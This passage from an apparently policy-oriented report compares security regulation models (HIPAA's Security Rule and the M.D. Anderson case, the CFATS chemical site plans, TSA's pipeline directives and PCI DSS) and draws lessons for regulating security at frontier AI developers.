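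The Office is very small for the number of organisations it oversees. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* cites the Office's estimate of 822,600 covered entities and 1,000,000 business associates. The 207 audits therefore reached about one organisation in 8,800. In a letter to the Inspector General, the Office wrote that its investigative staff fell 30% between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, from 130 to 91, while complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401. Complaints per investigator rose from about 88 to about 510, though these include civil rights cases unrelated to HIPAA.

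HHS's accounts of the next round of audits conflict. On a web page last reviewed on 31 December 2024, HHS announced that it had begun audits of 50 organisations, on the Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024 states that the Office began no audits that year because it lacked money. Perhaps the Office had announced the round but not yet started it. Even when complete, the round would cover only about one in 36,000 regulated organisations.

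In Kaplow's terms, HHS chose a form of law that is easy to write but expensive to apply, and then never had the budget to apply it widely. More specific wording would reduce the cost of each audit, but 91 investigators would still be too few for 1.8 million organisations.

### Enforcement after a breach

Most of the Office's security investigations start after something has gone wrong. In 2024 it opened 730 compliance reviews, 663 of them because an organisation had reported a breach affecting at least 500 people. It finished 1,370 complaint investigations and 797 compliance reviews that year. Twenty-two cases, about 1% of those it finished, ended in a settlement payment or a penalty, totalling $9,944,612. In many of the others, the organisation agreed to correct the problem.

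Cases that end in a payment can take years. In May 2017 the Office received a complaint about a ransomware attack on Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, a provider in Washington State, that compromised the data of 291,000 people. Cascade settled for $2.5 million in June 2024. Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma paid $90,000, also in 2024, after an attack that affected 14,273 people. The Office found that neither organisation had a compliant risk analysis.

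That finding recurs often, partly because it is easy to prove. An investigator can ask for the document and check whether it exists, whom it covers and when it was written. In practice, the HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces an open-ended rule largely through the part that is easiest to check. It relied on the same specification in a settlement with a small treatment centre, where a phishing attack had exposed the data of 1,980 patients.

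Paula Stannard, the director of the Office for Civil Rights, is widening its enforcement initiative on risk analysis to cover what organisations did with the results, according to the Health Care Compliance Association's *OCR Director Stannard* (2026). Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Office announced settlements over four ransomware breaches, which together affected more than 427,000 people. Checking whether an organisation acted on its analysis is a closer test of actual security, but investigators must then judge whether the response was adequate, and the rule gives them no scale for that.

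### Three lost devices and the words "a mechanism"

The best-known court test of the rule involves the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, which lost patient data three times. In 2012 someone stole a faculty member's laptop, which was unencrypted, had no password and held data on 29,021 people. That year a trainee also lost an unencrypted USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people. In 2013 a visiting researcher lost another, with data on nearly 3,600.

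The hospital reported the losses, and HHS fined it $4,348,000. Of this, $1,348,000 was for violating the encryption specification and $3 million was for disclosing patient data without permission. The department upheld the penalty at two levels of internal appeal. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000.

The case reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, Oldham (2021) wrote for a three-judge panel, which vacated the entire penalty for four independent reasons.

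The first reason concerned the wording of the encryption specification, which calls for an organisation to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt and decrypt patient data. M.D. Anderson had a written policy requiring staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices. It had given them a tool for this, the IronKey, and trained them to use it. It also had systems for encrypting emails and some files. HHS argued that three unencrypted devices proved a failure to comply. Oldham answered that they proved only that three people had not followed the mechanism, or that the hospital had not enforced it rigorously enough. The regulation does not specify how effective a mechanism must be or how widely an organisation must enforce it.

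Oldham illustrated the consequences of HHS's reading with a hypothetical organisation that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives. If a factory error left three unencrypted and a thief stole those three, HHS's reading would make the organisation liable for having no encryption mechanism.

The second reason concerned the word "disclosure". HHS had treated any loss of control over data as a disclosure. Oldham read the regulation as requiring an affirmative act and a recipient outside the organisation, and HHS conceded that it could not prove anyone outside had received the information.

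The third was inconsistency. A burglar had stolen an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients from an employee of Cedars-Sinai, another hospital system, and HHS had imposed no penalty. HHS replied that it judges each case on its own facts, and its administrative law judge had refused to compare penalties. Oldham held that an agency must explain why it treats similar cases differently, because otherwise it could "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies".

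The fourth reason was that HHS had applied the wrong penalty cap. HHS had found that the violations had "reasonable cause" and did not amount to wilful neglect. For that level of fault, Congress capped penalties at $100,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement, but HHS had used a cap of $1.5 million, a misreading it admitted in a public notice in 2019. The mistake affected the rest of the decision because the administrative law judge had justified the fine as a small fraction of the supposed maximum. HHS also could not show that the losses had caused physical, financial or reputational harm, or had kept anyone from getting care.

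### How much of the defeat came from neutral wording

Only the first of these reasons has much to do with technology neutrality. The problem there is that the encryption specification names a technique without stating the result it should achieve, rather than its neutrality exactly. An outcome-based version might have required that nobody who finds or steals a portable device can read the patient data on it. M.D. Anderson could still have chosen its own tools, and the stolen laptop would have been strong evidence of a violation.

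Such a version would need a limit to deal with Oldham's hypothetical, because a duty that covered every possible thief would make an organisation liable whenever a brilliant attacker broke good encryption. The drafter would have to specify the class of attacker, as the attacker draft does for model weights, and probably allow for isolated mistakes that the organisation finds and corrects quickly. These additions concern coverage and strength, and none requires naming a product.

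The case also did not test the freedom to decline an addressable measure. Both sides agreed that M.D. Anderson had considered encryption reasonable and appropriate, so Oldham did not take that freedom into account. HHS did not base the penalty on the risk management specification, though that specification better fits the complaint that the hospital had a policy and did not enforce it.

The other three reasons reflect HHS's own conduct. The court ruled against HHS on disclosure because HHS had stretched an ordinary definition. The penalty cap is a precise dollar figure, and HHS still got it wrong. The inconsistency is slightly harder to attribute to HHS alone, because an open-ended rule leaves more to be decided case by case and so creates more chances to treat people unequally. But HHS could have reduced that risk by publishing the factors that separated Cedars-Sinai from M.D. Anderson,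 or by giving reasons when M.D. Anderson raised the comparison.

A regulator that relies on open wording needs to publish its interpretation before it punishes anyone. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but HHS never argued that the text was ambiguous, so the judges interpreted it themselves. An AI security regulator overseeing a handful of developers would also risk having a court interpret its rules without deferring to it, and those developers could spend more on lawyers than most clinics can.

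### What the 2025 proposal would change

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2025) justified it mainly by the growth in attacks. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of reported breaches doubled and the number of people affected rose more than tenfold. Large breaches in 2023 alone affected over 160 million people. The proposal has four main elements:

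- It would end the addressable category, so that every specification would be required, with limited exceptions.
- It would expressly require encryption and multifactor authentication, again with exceptions.
- Organisations would have to keep an inventory of their technology assets and map how patient data moves through their systems.
- They would have to review their security measures at least every 12 months, and also when relevant changes occur.

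HHS presents much of this as clarifying existing duties. A thorough risk analysis already requires an organisation to know what equipment it has and where its data goes. Encryption is now built into most software, and affordable tools exist where it is not, so HHS believes the reasonable-and-appropriate test already requires it in most circumstances. The two-doctor clinic in the earlier example reached the same conclusion when it reviewed its 2005 memo. Under the proposal, the clinic would not need a review to reach that conclusion, and an auditor would not need to assess its reasoning.

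The exceptions to the encryption requirement would include older technology that cannot support encryption and patients who ask for an unencrypted copy of their records. An organisation that keeps old technology would need a written plan to replace it, and compensating controls in the meantime. The hospital group with unencryptable scanners would therefore do roughly what a careful organisation does now. The main difference is that the regulation would define the acceptable reasons for not encrypting, instead of letting each organisation make its own case.

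HHS went further than the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises the department on HIPAA, had recommended. The committee wanted to remove only the option of adopting neither a listed measure nor an alternative, so organisations could still have used a documented, reasonable alternative. It also wanted HHS to define compensating controls more specifically and to give examples for a wider range of organisations.

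The department's case for abolishing the addressable category is weaker than its case for tightening the rule. It worries that some organisations treat addressable measures as optional, and it cites the 2016 and 2017 audits as evidence of poor compliance. But those audits found widespread failure to meet specifications that were already required, so calling more specifications "required" may not change much by itself. A 2021 survey of health care cybersecurity professionals is better evidence for the department's concern. Only half of the respondents reported encrypting data in transit throughout their organisations, years after that had become cheap. The department considered removing the category in 2013 but declined because it feared losing flexibility.

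The proposal also responds to M.D. Anderson. HHS disagrees that an agreement signed by employees can count as a mechanism, and it proposes to define "implement" and "deploy" to make clear that organisations must have encryption in place throughout their systems. This change would fix the defect that Oldham identified, and HHS could have made it without abolishing the addressable category.

The proposed rule would be more technology-specific than the present one because it would name encryption and multifactor authentication, but it would leave the choice of products open. HHS still holds that security standards should be technology-neutral. The rule would keep the existing scaling factors and add another. A small practice could still choose cheaper ways to meet a standard, but it could no longer cite its size as a reason not to encrypt.

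### What the proposal asks about AI

The proposal discusses AI in section IV.K.2, within a request for information that also covers quantum computing and virtual reality. HHS says the Security Rule already protects patient data in AI training sets and models that a regulated organisation maintains. It expects an organisation that uses an AI tool to include the tool in its risk analysis, and to consider what patient data the tool can access and who receives its output. HHS asks the public whether it has fully understood how the rule applies to new technologies, and whether any technology could endanger patient data in ways the rule could not address unless amended.

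The section proposes no controls specific to AI, as expected of a technology-neutral rule. The existing duty covers a hospital's new chatbot as soon as it handles patient records. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics had asked HHS to go somewhat further and reinforce the need to account for AI systems and data in every risk analysis of new technology. Many organisations already had reason to do this, since about half of the health care cybersecurity professionals in a 2023 survey said their organisations permitted generative AI.

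The protection applies only where patient data is present. A developer that trained a valuable model on other data could lose the weights without breaching HIPAA, even if hospitals were among its customers.

### Objections, and a delay to 2027

Small and rural providers have the strongest grounds for complaint. HHS acknowledges that they struggle to recruit security staff, often run equipment its makers no longer support, and must weigh security spending against clinical needs. The proposed timetable is also short. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and organisations would then have 180 days to comply, with extra time only for rewriting contracts with business associates.

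HHS answers that small providers are attractive targets because their defences are weak, and that their patients may have nowhere else to go. A small hospital in Colorado estimated that recovering from a 2019 attack took a full year of one employee's time. A rural hospital in Illinois announced its closure in 2023, partly because an attack two years earlier had stopped it from submitting insurance claims for months. Some residents would have to travel about 30 minutes to the nearest emergency room.

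These examples are good evidence that small providers need better security, but much weaker evidence that they can afford it, which is what the objection is about. HHS asserts that small providers have the capability, and cites a programme of private-sector help announced in June 2024 and the flexibility that would remain in the rule.

In February 2025 a group of industry associations, including the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives and the Medical Group Management Association, asked the new administration to rescind the proposal. They regarded it as an unfunded mandate that would strain hospitals' finances. HHS had estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. The associations also argued that the proposal conflicted with a 2021 law that requires HHS to consider an organisation's recognised security practices when it decides on penalties and audits. A uniform list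 of requirements fits awkwardly with that law, but the two could coexist, because HHS could require encryption from everyone and still be more lenient towards an organisation that had followed a recognised framework for the past year.

The administration has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. In July 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that HHS had moved the date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The firm suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that most reduce risk. Many vendors of compliance products wrongly describe the new requirements as final. Until HHS acts, encryption remains addressable and the regulation specifies only "a mechanism" for it.

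## Chemical plants and pipelines: outcomes set by government, plans approved by inspectors

HIPAA lets organisations judge their own security measures, and HHS usually examines their reasoning only after a breach. In two other US programmes, the government reviews security plans in advance. Officials set the results that a chemical plant or pipeline must achieve, the company writes a plan to achieve them, and officials approve the plan and then inspect the site against it.

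The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) this way from 2007 until the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. Its Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered named controls for pipelines in 2021, then replaced them with required outcomes a year later. HHS now proposes the opposite change for HIPAA.

### How a chemical site came under the rule

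CFATS applied to sites based on the chemicals they stored, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The regulation lists more than 300 chemicals, including ammonia and chlorine, with a threshold amount for each. DHS chose chemicals that an attacker could release over the surrounding area, steal to make weapons, or mix with a common substance such as water to cause serious harm. The rule therefore covered universities, paint makers and food companies as well as chemical manufacturers.

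The list made the rule very specific about whom it covered, while leaving the choice of defences open. It did for chemicals roughly what the training-compute threshold does in the EU's AI Act. Crossing a threshold only started the process, though:

1. Within 60 days of acquiring a threshold amount, the site filled in an online survey about its chemicals and how it stored them.
2. DHS assessed the site's vulnerability, the likely consequences of an attack and the threat of one. It released lower-risk sites from further duties and put the rest into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.
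3. A high-risk site had 120 days to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, which described the measures it already had and those it intended to add.
4. Analysts reviewed the plan and could suggest changes. Inspectors then visited to check that the plan was accurate and its measures appropriate.
5. DHS approved the plan, and the site had to carry it out.
6. Inspectors returned, usually 12 to 18 months later for the first such visit, to check that the site was still following the plan.

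About 3,300 sites were in the programme in February 2020. A site that failed to correct a deficiency by the date DHS set could face civil penalties.

The tiers were based on risk, so a small warehouse full of chlorine could be in a higher tier than a large factory that kept very little of it. This avoided the conflict between size and danger that HIPAA's four factors leave unresolved.

### How approval turned an outcome into a checklist

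Each plan had to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as fences, deliveries, staff vetting and record keeping. The cybersecurity standard required sites to "deter cyber sabotage", which included preventing unauthorised access, on site or remotely, to critical process controls and business systems. A site could choose its own measures, provided DHS judged that they achieved the necessary level of performance.

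An inspector could hardly check a site against a sentence that broad. Once DHS had approved the site's plan, however, the inspector could check the site against that. If the plan included annual cybersecurity training and password changes, the inspector could ask for the training records and check when the passwords were last changed. The approved plan was in effect a prescriptive standard for one site. If HHS had approved a plan in which M.D. Anderson committed to encrypting every portable drive, the hospital would have found it much harder to argue that a policy and some training amounted to "a mechanism".

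Judging every plan in advance takes staff. CFATS had 136 inspectors in July 2019, about one for every 24 sites, whereas HHS has had roughly one investigator for every 20,000 regulated organisations. An approved-plan system therefore seems much more feasible for frontier AI, which has few developers, than for health care. Mitch and colleagues' illustrative regime for high-risk developers uses a similar sequence of tiers, plans and inspections.

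### What the inspectors could and could not check

DHS also sorted sites by how far they relied on networked systems to control or protect their chemicals. This cyber integration level was an internal label, separate from the four tiers. It determined who inspected the site and which measures they expected to find, as GAO reports:

| Cyber integration | Estimated share of sites | Expertise for the inspection | Main measures expected |
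|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 76% | Any inspector | Security policies, access control, password management, incident reporting, training |
| Partial | 20% | An inspector with extra cyber training, or a headquarters analyst | All of the above, plus regular audits, a record of the system's design and boundaries, and stronger access controls |
| Significant | 4% | Knowledge from a headquarters cyber analyst | All of the above, plus network monitoring, limits on remote access, back-up power and recovery plans |

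The regulation named no controls, but it came with a fairly detailed list of them for the people applying it. Officials probably needed the list, because 136 inspectors would otherwise each have interpreted "deter cyber sabotage" differently. The list also left sites with less freedom in practice than the regulation formally gave them.

The programme had only two cyber analysts to support its inspectors, and about 130 sites were in the most computerised group. GAO found that the programme did not systematically track each inspector's cyber skills and had no process for checking whether their training worked.

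Inspectors read policies and network maps, toured server rooms and asked operators what had changed. They did not run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, or touch a site's network at all, because doing so could disrupt the plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but staff could refuse and offer paperwork instead if they decided that the demonstration would break company policy.

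Inspectors have good reason to be careful around equipment that controls chlorine, but an inspector who only reads about a firewall may miss that it is badly configured. GAO had also recommended in 2018 that DHS track how much the programme reduced sites' vulnerability, and DHS had not finished doing so by April 2020. DHS could count approved plans and completed inspections, but could not say how much safer they had made the plants.

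### Eleven years with the same guidance

In May 2009 DHS published guidance on all 18 standards. It gave examples of measures that might satisfy each one, to help sites write their plans and officials judge them consistently. None of the examples was compulsory. DHS expected to update the guidance periodically to reflect experience and new security methods.

DHS had neither reviewed nor updated it by 2020, when GAO examined the programme. Officials had no documented process for doing so, but they agreed that a review could help, given developments such as cloud computing. Process control systems had also changed, as companies replaced specialised equipment with cheaper devices that used ordinary networks and allowed remote access.

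It is less clear how far the guidance had fallen behind. In 2014 DHS compared the guidance's cybersecurity content with a new voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes widely used security guidance. DHS found no significant gaps, but identified some possible improvements, such as protecting removable media and controlling changes to system configurations. Another comparison the next year found a few topics missing, including how to use lessons from an incident in later recovery plans.

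The outdated guidance posed the greatest risk to the companies with the least expertise, because they might still depend on it. GAO interviewed five industry associations, and representatives of three called the guidance a helpful baseline. Two said it had become less relevant to their larger members, which had moved on to other standards. One of those two added that smaller companies probably still found it useful.

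DHS issued newer handbooks and procedures for its inspectors, but it did not write them to help sites choose measures. A small company could prepare its plan from a 2009 document while its inspector used a later one.

Nathan Anderson, who directed the GAO study, told Chemistry World that the outdated guidance left "very little assurance that facilities are, in fact, secured". That is a fair conclusion about assurance, but GAO did not show that any particular plant had become less secure. Its auditors observed only two inspections, and they said their observations could not be generalized to other inspections. DHS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to review the guidance routinely.

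### The end of the programme's authority

Congress had to renew the authority for CFATS periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Two days before the deadline, a senator blocked a motion to take up the bill. The Senate then left for its recess, and the authority expired on 28 July.

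Once the programme ended, the plans were no longer binding. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, announced in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals and carry out their plans. Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press that the duty to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism had also lapsed. CISA encouraged sites to keep their fences and passwords, and offered help to those that wanted it.

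The programme has had unusual support from the companies it regulated. 3E, a compliance firm, reports that chemical industry groups and members of both parties want it back, and that Representative Laurel Lee proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress does not appear to have restored it.

### The pipeline directive of July 2021

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to halt its operations, which caused fuel shortages and a week of panic buying along the US East Coast. TSA responded that month with a directive requiring critical pipeline operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their own weaknesses. In July it issued a second directive with technical requirements. A statute lets TSA issue such directives at once, without public comment, when it decides this is necessary for transport security.

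TSA sent the July directive directly to operators and restricted it from public disclosure (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). According to a news report circulated on the BreachExchange mailing list, its requirements included antivirus protection, multifactor authentication, separation of networks and a change of all passwords, with deadlines between 60 and 365 days. Operators could propose alternatives for TSA to review, one pipeline segment at a time.

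The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* reports that TSA received more than 380 requests for exceptions, which TSA called unprecedented. The directive covered only the most critical operators, and a related law puts their number at 100, so many companies must have asked for several exceptions each. TSA was already reviewing security company by company, by handling requests for exceptions to a list of requirements that did not fit.

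Trade associations complained that TSA had not consulted them adequately and that the measures ignored differences between companies' systems. Much of the trouble came from the machines that control valves and pumps, which often could not support multifactor authentication (Dragos, 2022). The limits on sharing the directive also made it harder to get advice. Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, said that TSA had "screwed this up". Ron Fabela of SynSaber called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords" in The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* (2022). Both men's companies sell security products for industrial systems, so they had some interest in the rules.

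The associations also warned that the measures could cause operational problems, but TSA had received no report of a disruption caused by the directive. The fear may have been exaggerated, or operators may have avoided disruptions by asking for exceptions first.

Enforcement was also patchy. An audit by the department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023) found that TSA had considered and partly addressed the industry's comments, but had not made sure that every operator met the 2021 requirements on time. HSToday reported that TSA had no formal system for tracking compliance. Named controls are supposed to make it easy for a regulator to tell who has adopted them, but TSA made poor use of this advantage.

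### The replacement, and one requirement in both versions

TSA replaced the directive in July 2022 with one that DHS described as "more performance-based and less prescriptive". Axios' *DHS rework of pipeline cybersecurity rules placates industry* (2022) reported the change as a win for pipeline companies. The new directive set outcomes in areas such as access control, continuous monitoring and software patching, and TSA (2022) required each operator to write a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan describing its own measures for achieving them.

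Operators had 90 days to submit the plan. TSA set itself no deadline for approving it, and each operator had to follow the old prescriptive measures until TSA approved its plan (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities*, 2022). Operators therefore had a strong reason to submit a plan that TSA could accept quickly, and no pipeline went without binding requirements during the change. By July 2024, TSA had approved a plan for every operator it had identified as critical.

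The password requirement shows how the wording changed. The 2021 directive required companies to "change all passwords", in the news report's paraphrase. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), a later edition of the outcome-based directive, requires "a schedule for memorized secret authenticator resets", meaning password resets. An operator that will not reset some passwords on schedule must have "documented and defined mitigation measures" and a timeframe for completing them.

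An inspector could have checked compliance with the first version by asking whether any password was older than the order. For the second, the inspector has to read the schedule, see whether the company kept to it and judge the exceptions. The second version also gives the operator a lawful way to deal with an old controller whose password nobody can change without stopping the pipeline. But the directive sets no maximum interval between resets, so a lax schedule is a breach only if TSA refuses to approve it.

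The newer text on multifactor authentication is similar. An operator may use other controls if they provide "risk mitigation commensurate to multi-factor authentication", and must specify its compensating controls if it omits multifactor authentication at certain control-room workstations. Multifactor authentication is still the benchmark for any substitute, which gives a reviewer more to go on than HIPAA's "equivalent", although two engineers could still disagree about whether a locked control room meets it.

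The 2024 directive is also public, while the operators' plans are confidential. TSA may have restricted the first version because it listed required defences, which would help an attacker much more than a list of outcomes.

### Yearly assessments and changes to the plan

Besides the implementation plan, each operator needs an incident response plan and a plan for assessing its own defences. It must submit the assessment plan to TSA for approval every year and report the results. The assessments must cover at least a third of the measures in the implementation plan each year, and all of them over any three years. The figure was 30% in an earlier edition, which would have left a tenth of the measures unexamined after three years. TSA corrected the figure in 2024 after companies asked what it meant.

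The assessments must include a review of the network's design at least every two years, along with methods such as penetration testing of ordinary information systems. They go further than the chemical inspections did. TSA can also demand firewall rules, activity logs and up to 24 hours of recorded network traffic. But the directive does not require the assessors to be independent of the people who run the controls, so some of these assessments may not be audits in the sense used here.

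An operator must ask TSA to amend its implementation plan when it makes a "permanent" change to an approved measure, meaning one intended to last 45 days or more. It has 50 days after the change takes effect to file the request. Pipelines change slowly enough for this delay to be tolerable. But a company that revised its defences every month could operate for a year under measures TSA had never approved, without filing a request, if it intended each revision to last less than 45 days.

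TSA has intended for some time to make these requirements permanent. It asked for public comments in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2022) and published a full proposed rule in November 2024. The rule was still not final in May 2025, when another edition of the directive took effect (Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F*, 2025).

### Whether the neutral rule aged better

The usual argument for neutral rules is that they last. These two programmes appear to support it, since the chemical standard was still in use after 13 years, while the pipeline directive needed replacing after one.

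The sentence about cyber sabotage remained applicable as technology changed. Its duty to prevent unauthorised remote access covers a cloud service as well as it did older connections, and GAO did not ask DHS to rewrite it. But a site manager could not write a plan from that sentence alone, and the guidance that supplied the detail became outdated. DHS could have revised the guidance without amending the regulation or going to Congress, which is supposed to be a main advantage of this kind of rule, but it did not do so for more than a decade. Nobody outside DHS had much reason to press for a revision either. A chemical company whose plan had passed under the 2009 guidance would gain little by asking for stricter guidance, whereas pipeline operators complained loudly about controls they could not install.

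The pipeline directive fitted badly from the first day because TSA wrote one list in a hurry for companies with very different equipment. Its requirements did not really go out of date. Multifactor authentication, for example, was no more obsolete in July 2022 than it had been a year earlier. The directive is therefore good evidence for letting operators choose their own measures when their systems vary, but weak evidence that specific requirements go out of date. A list drafted with more time and open consultation might have lasted much longer.

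Parts of the replacement directive will also become outdated, such as its references to macro scripts and to Tor exit nodes, the points where traffic leaves the Tor anonymity network. Its patching requirement should last longer, because it requires operators to prioritize the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA can change operators' priorities by adding a vulnerability to the catalogue, without anyone redrafting the directive.

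TSA's directives also expire, normally after a year, so officials have to review the text regularly, and they corrected the 30% figure in one of those renewals. CFATS had an expiry date too, but it covered the whole programme, so one blocked motion in the Senate released every site from its plan. An expiry date on the 2009 guidance alone would have made DHS review it without putting the inspections at risk.

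## Payment cards: named controls with a route to alternatives

TSA's list of named controls for pipelines lasted a year. The payment card industry has used a much longer list, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), since 2004 and has revised it several times. Private companies write this prescriptive standard and enforce it through contracts. A company can replace many of the named controls with its own if an assessor tests the replacements.

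### Who writes the standard and who has to prove compliance

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) traces the first version of the payment card security standard to a programme led by Visa. In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard. US federal law does not require compliance, though a few states refer to the standard in their own laws. The card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle merchants' card payments) decide who must prove compliance. They can fine a merchant $5,000 to $100,000 a month until it fixes a problem, and after a breach they may stop it from taking cards.

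Few shops could survive that last penalty, and an industry scheme for AI would have no comparable one. One regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI developers is a certification run by an industry consortium, with outside audits and a public list of certified firms. They expect developers to have little incentive to join, because one that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation.

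The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), groups its 12 main requirements under six aims:

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure networks and systems | 1. Network security controls; 2. Secure configurations |
| Protect account data | 3. Protection of stored data; 4. Strong cryptography when card data crosses public networks |
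| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Protection from malicious software; 6. Secure development and maintenance of software |
| Control access | 7. Access only for those who need it; 8. Identification and authentication of users; 9. Limits on physical access |
| Monitor and test | 10. Logging and monitoring of access; 11. Regular security tests |
| Maintain a policy | 12. Policies and programmes that support security |

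The detail is in the layers below these headings. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 separate controls in the 2016 version. The standard even defines "every three months" as at least once every 90 to 92 days.

The number of card transactions a merchant handles each year determines how it proves that it complies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes levels that roughly matched most card brands' rules in 2019. Merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year needed an on-site audit by a Council-approved Qualified Security Assessor. For those with 1 million to 6 million, the audit could be required or optional. Smaller merchants filled in a self-assessment questionnaire and had an outside company scan their systems over the internet every quarter. Most online merchants are in this last group.

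The number of cards a merchant handles mainly affects who checks its security, whereas HIPAA's four factors affect how much security a clinic must have. A small shop that stores card numbers must still protect them as the standard prescribes. Card volume is also a reasonable guide to how much harm a breach could do, because a merchant that handles few cards can lose only a few.

### Why a detailed list can work for card data

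Merchants all protect much the same data. A card number has a well-known format, so software can search a company's systems for copies that should not be there. The Council can therefore write fixed rules for each piece of data. A merchant may store the card number only in unreadable form, and generally may not keep the three- or four-digit verification code after the bank authorises the payment, even encrypted. HHS could hardly have banned hospitals from keeping parts of a medical record in the same way, since they need nearly everything in it for years.

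Merchants can also make their systems more alike by keeping card data on a separate part of their network or paying a specialist to process payments. Many of the requirements then no longer apply to the rest of the business. Merchants that use a specialist remain responsible for making sure it protects the data.

With so many similar merchants, card security fits Kaplow's case for precise commands much better than pipelines do.

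### Numbered versions and long transitions

The Council deals with obsolescence mostly by replacing the standard with a new version. It published version 4.0 in March 2022 and retired the previous version two years later. According to slides from the PCI Security Standards Council (2025), version 4.0 added 64 requirements, of which 13 applied immediately and 51 were only recommended until 31 March 2025. Merchants had up to three years to buy equipment and change their procedures, far longer than TSA gave pipeline operators.

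The process is orderly but slow. According to Digital Transactions, the Council first asked for feedback on the old version in late 2017. The last of the new requirements took effect more than seven years later. The next revision began in 2026 with the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1*. The Council can publish guidance quickly between versions, such as the supplement on AI systems that *Just Published* (Malone, 2026) announced in September, but supplements cannot add or replace requirements.

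Some of the revisions have made the standard more technology-neutral. The heading of Requirement 5 once required regular antivirus updates, but now refers only to protection from malicious software. Requirement 1 covers "network security controls", which can include the cloud services and virtual devices that now do the work of physical firewalls. This shift toward naming functions where possible seems to have come from twenty years of experience revising a specific list.

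### Two ways to depart from a requirement

A company that cannot meet a requirement as written, because of a documented technical or business constraint, may use a compensating control. The substitute must:

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
- give a similar level of defence;
- go beyond what the standard already requires for the item in question;
- deal with any extra risk that the departure creates.

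The Council illustrates this with a company that cannot fix a software flaw because the vendor has not yet released an update. The company could isolate the affected system, let only the necessary devices connect to it and monitor all traffic to it. But a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot compensate by making them longer, because the standard already requires strong passwords and an eavesdropper can read a long password as easily as a short one. A compensating control also cannot make up for a missed task, such as last quarter's scan.

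Version 4 added the customized approach, for companies that could meet a requirement but would rather do something else. Most requirements now have a stated objective, which a company on this route must meet instead of the requirement itself. The PCI Security Standards Council's June 2026 guidance, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, says that people often misunderstand the two options and that the customized approach suits only organisations with strong risk management.

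Both routes resemble HIPAA's addressable specifications, but an assessor must examine the substitute at every annual assessment. Comparing unlike controls is still difficult, because the assessor has to judge what counts as "a similar level of defence", but the standard specifies who makes the comparison and when.

### One requirement under both approaches

Requirement 1.2.1 covers the rules that firewalls and similar tools use to decide which traffic to let through. Under the defined approach, the ordinary route, a company must define, implement and maintain configuration standards for those rules. In the Council's two tests, the assessor reads the standards and then checks whether the actual settings match them.

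Suppose a retailer runs its payment system in the cloud, where servers start and stop all day. Its software writes temporary traffic rules for each new server and deletes them when the server stops, so the company has no fixed set of rules for a conventional standard to describe. It chooses the customized approach, whose objective here is that the way these controls are configured and operate is defined and consistently applied. The work then goes as follows:

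1. The retailer documents its control and explains how it meets the objective.
2. It analyses the risk. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* asks for an analysis showing protection at least equivalent to the original requirement. Senior management must approve the evidence and the retailer must repeat the analysis at least every 12 months, according to the text of Requirement 12.3.2 reproduced by WithPCI.
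3. It tests the control, and records what it tested, how, when and with what results.
4. It monitors the control and keeps evidence that it still works.
5. The assessor reviews all of this, devises suitable tests and carries them out. For example, the assessor might start a server, attempt a forbidden connection and check that the software blocks it.

The assessor's test in this example is better evidence of security than comparing a document with some settings, but it costs more, and a second assessor might have devised an easier test. An assessor who helped to design the control is not allowed to assess it, which removes one conflict of interest.

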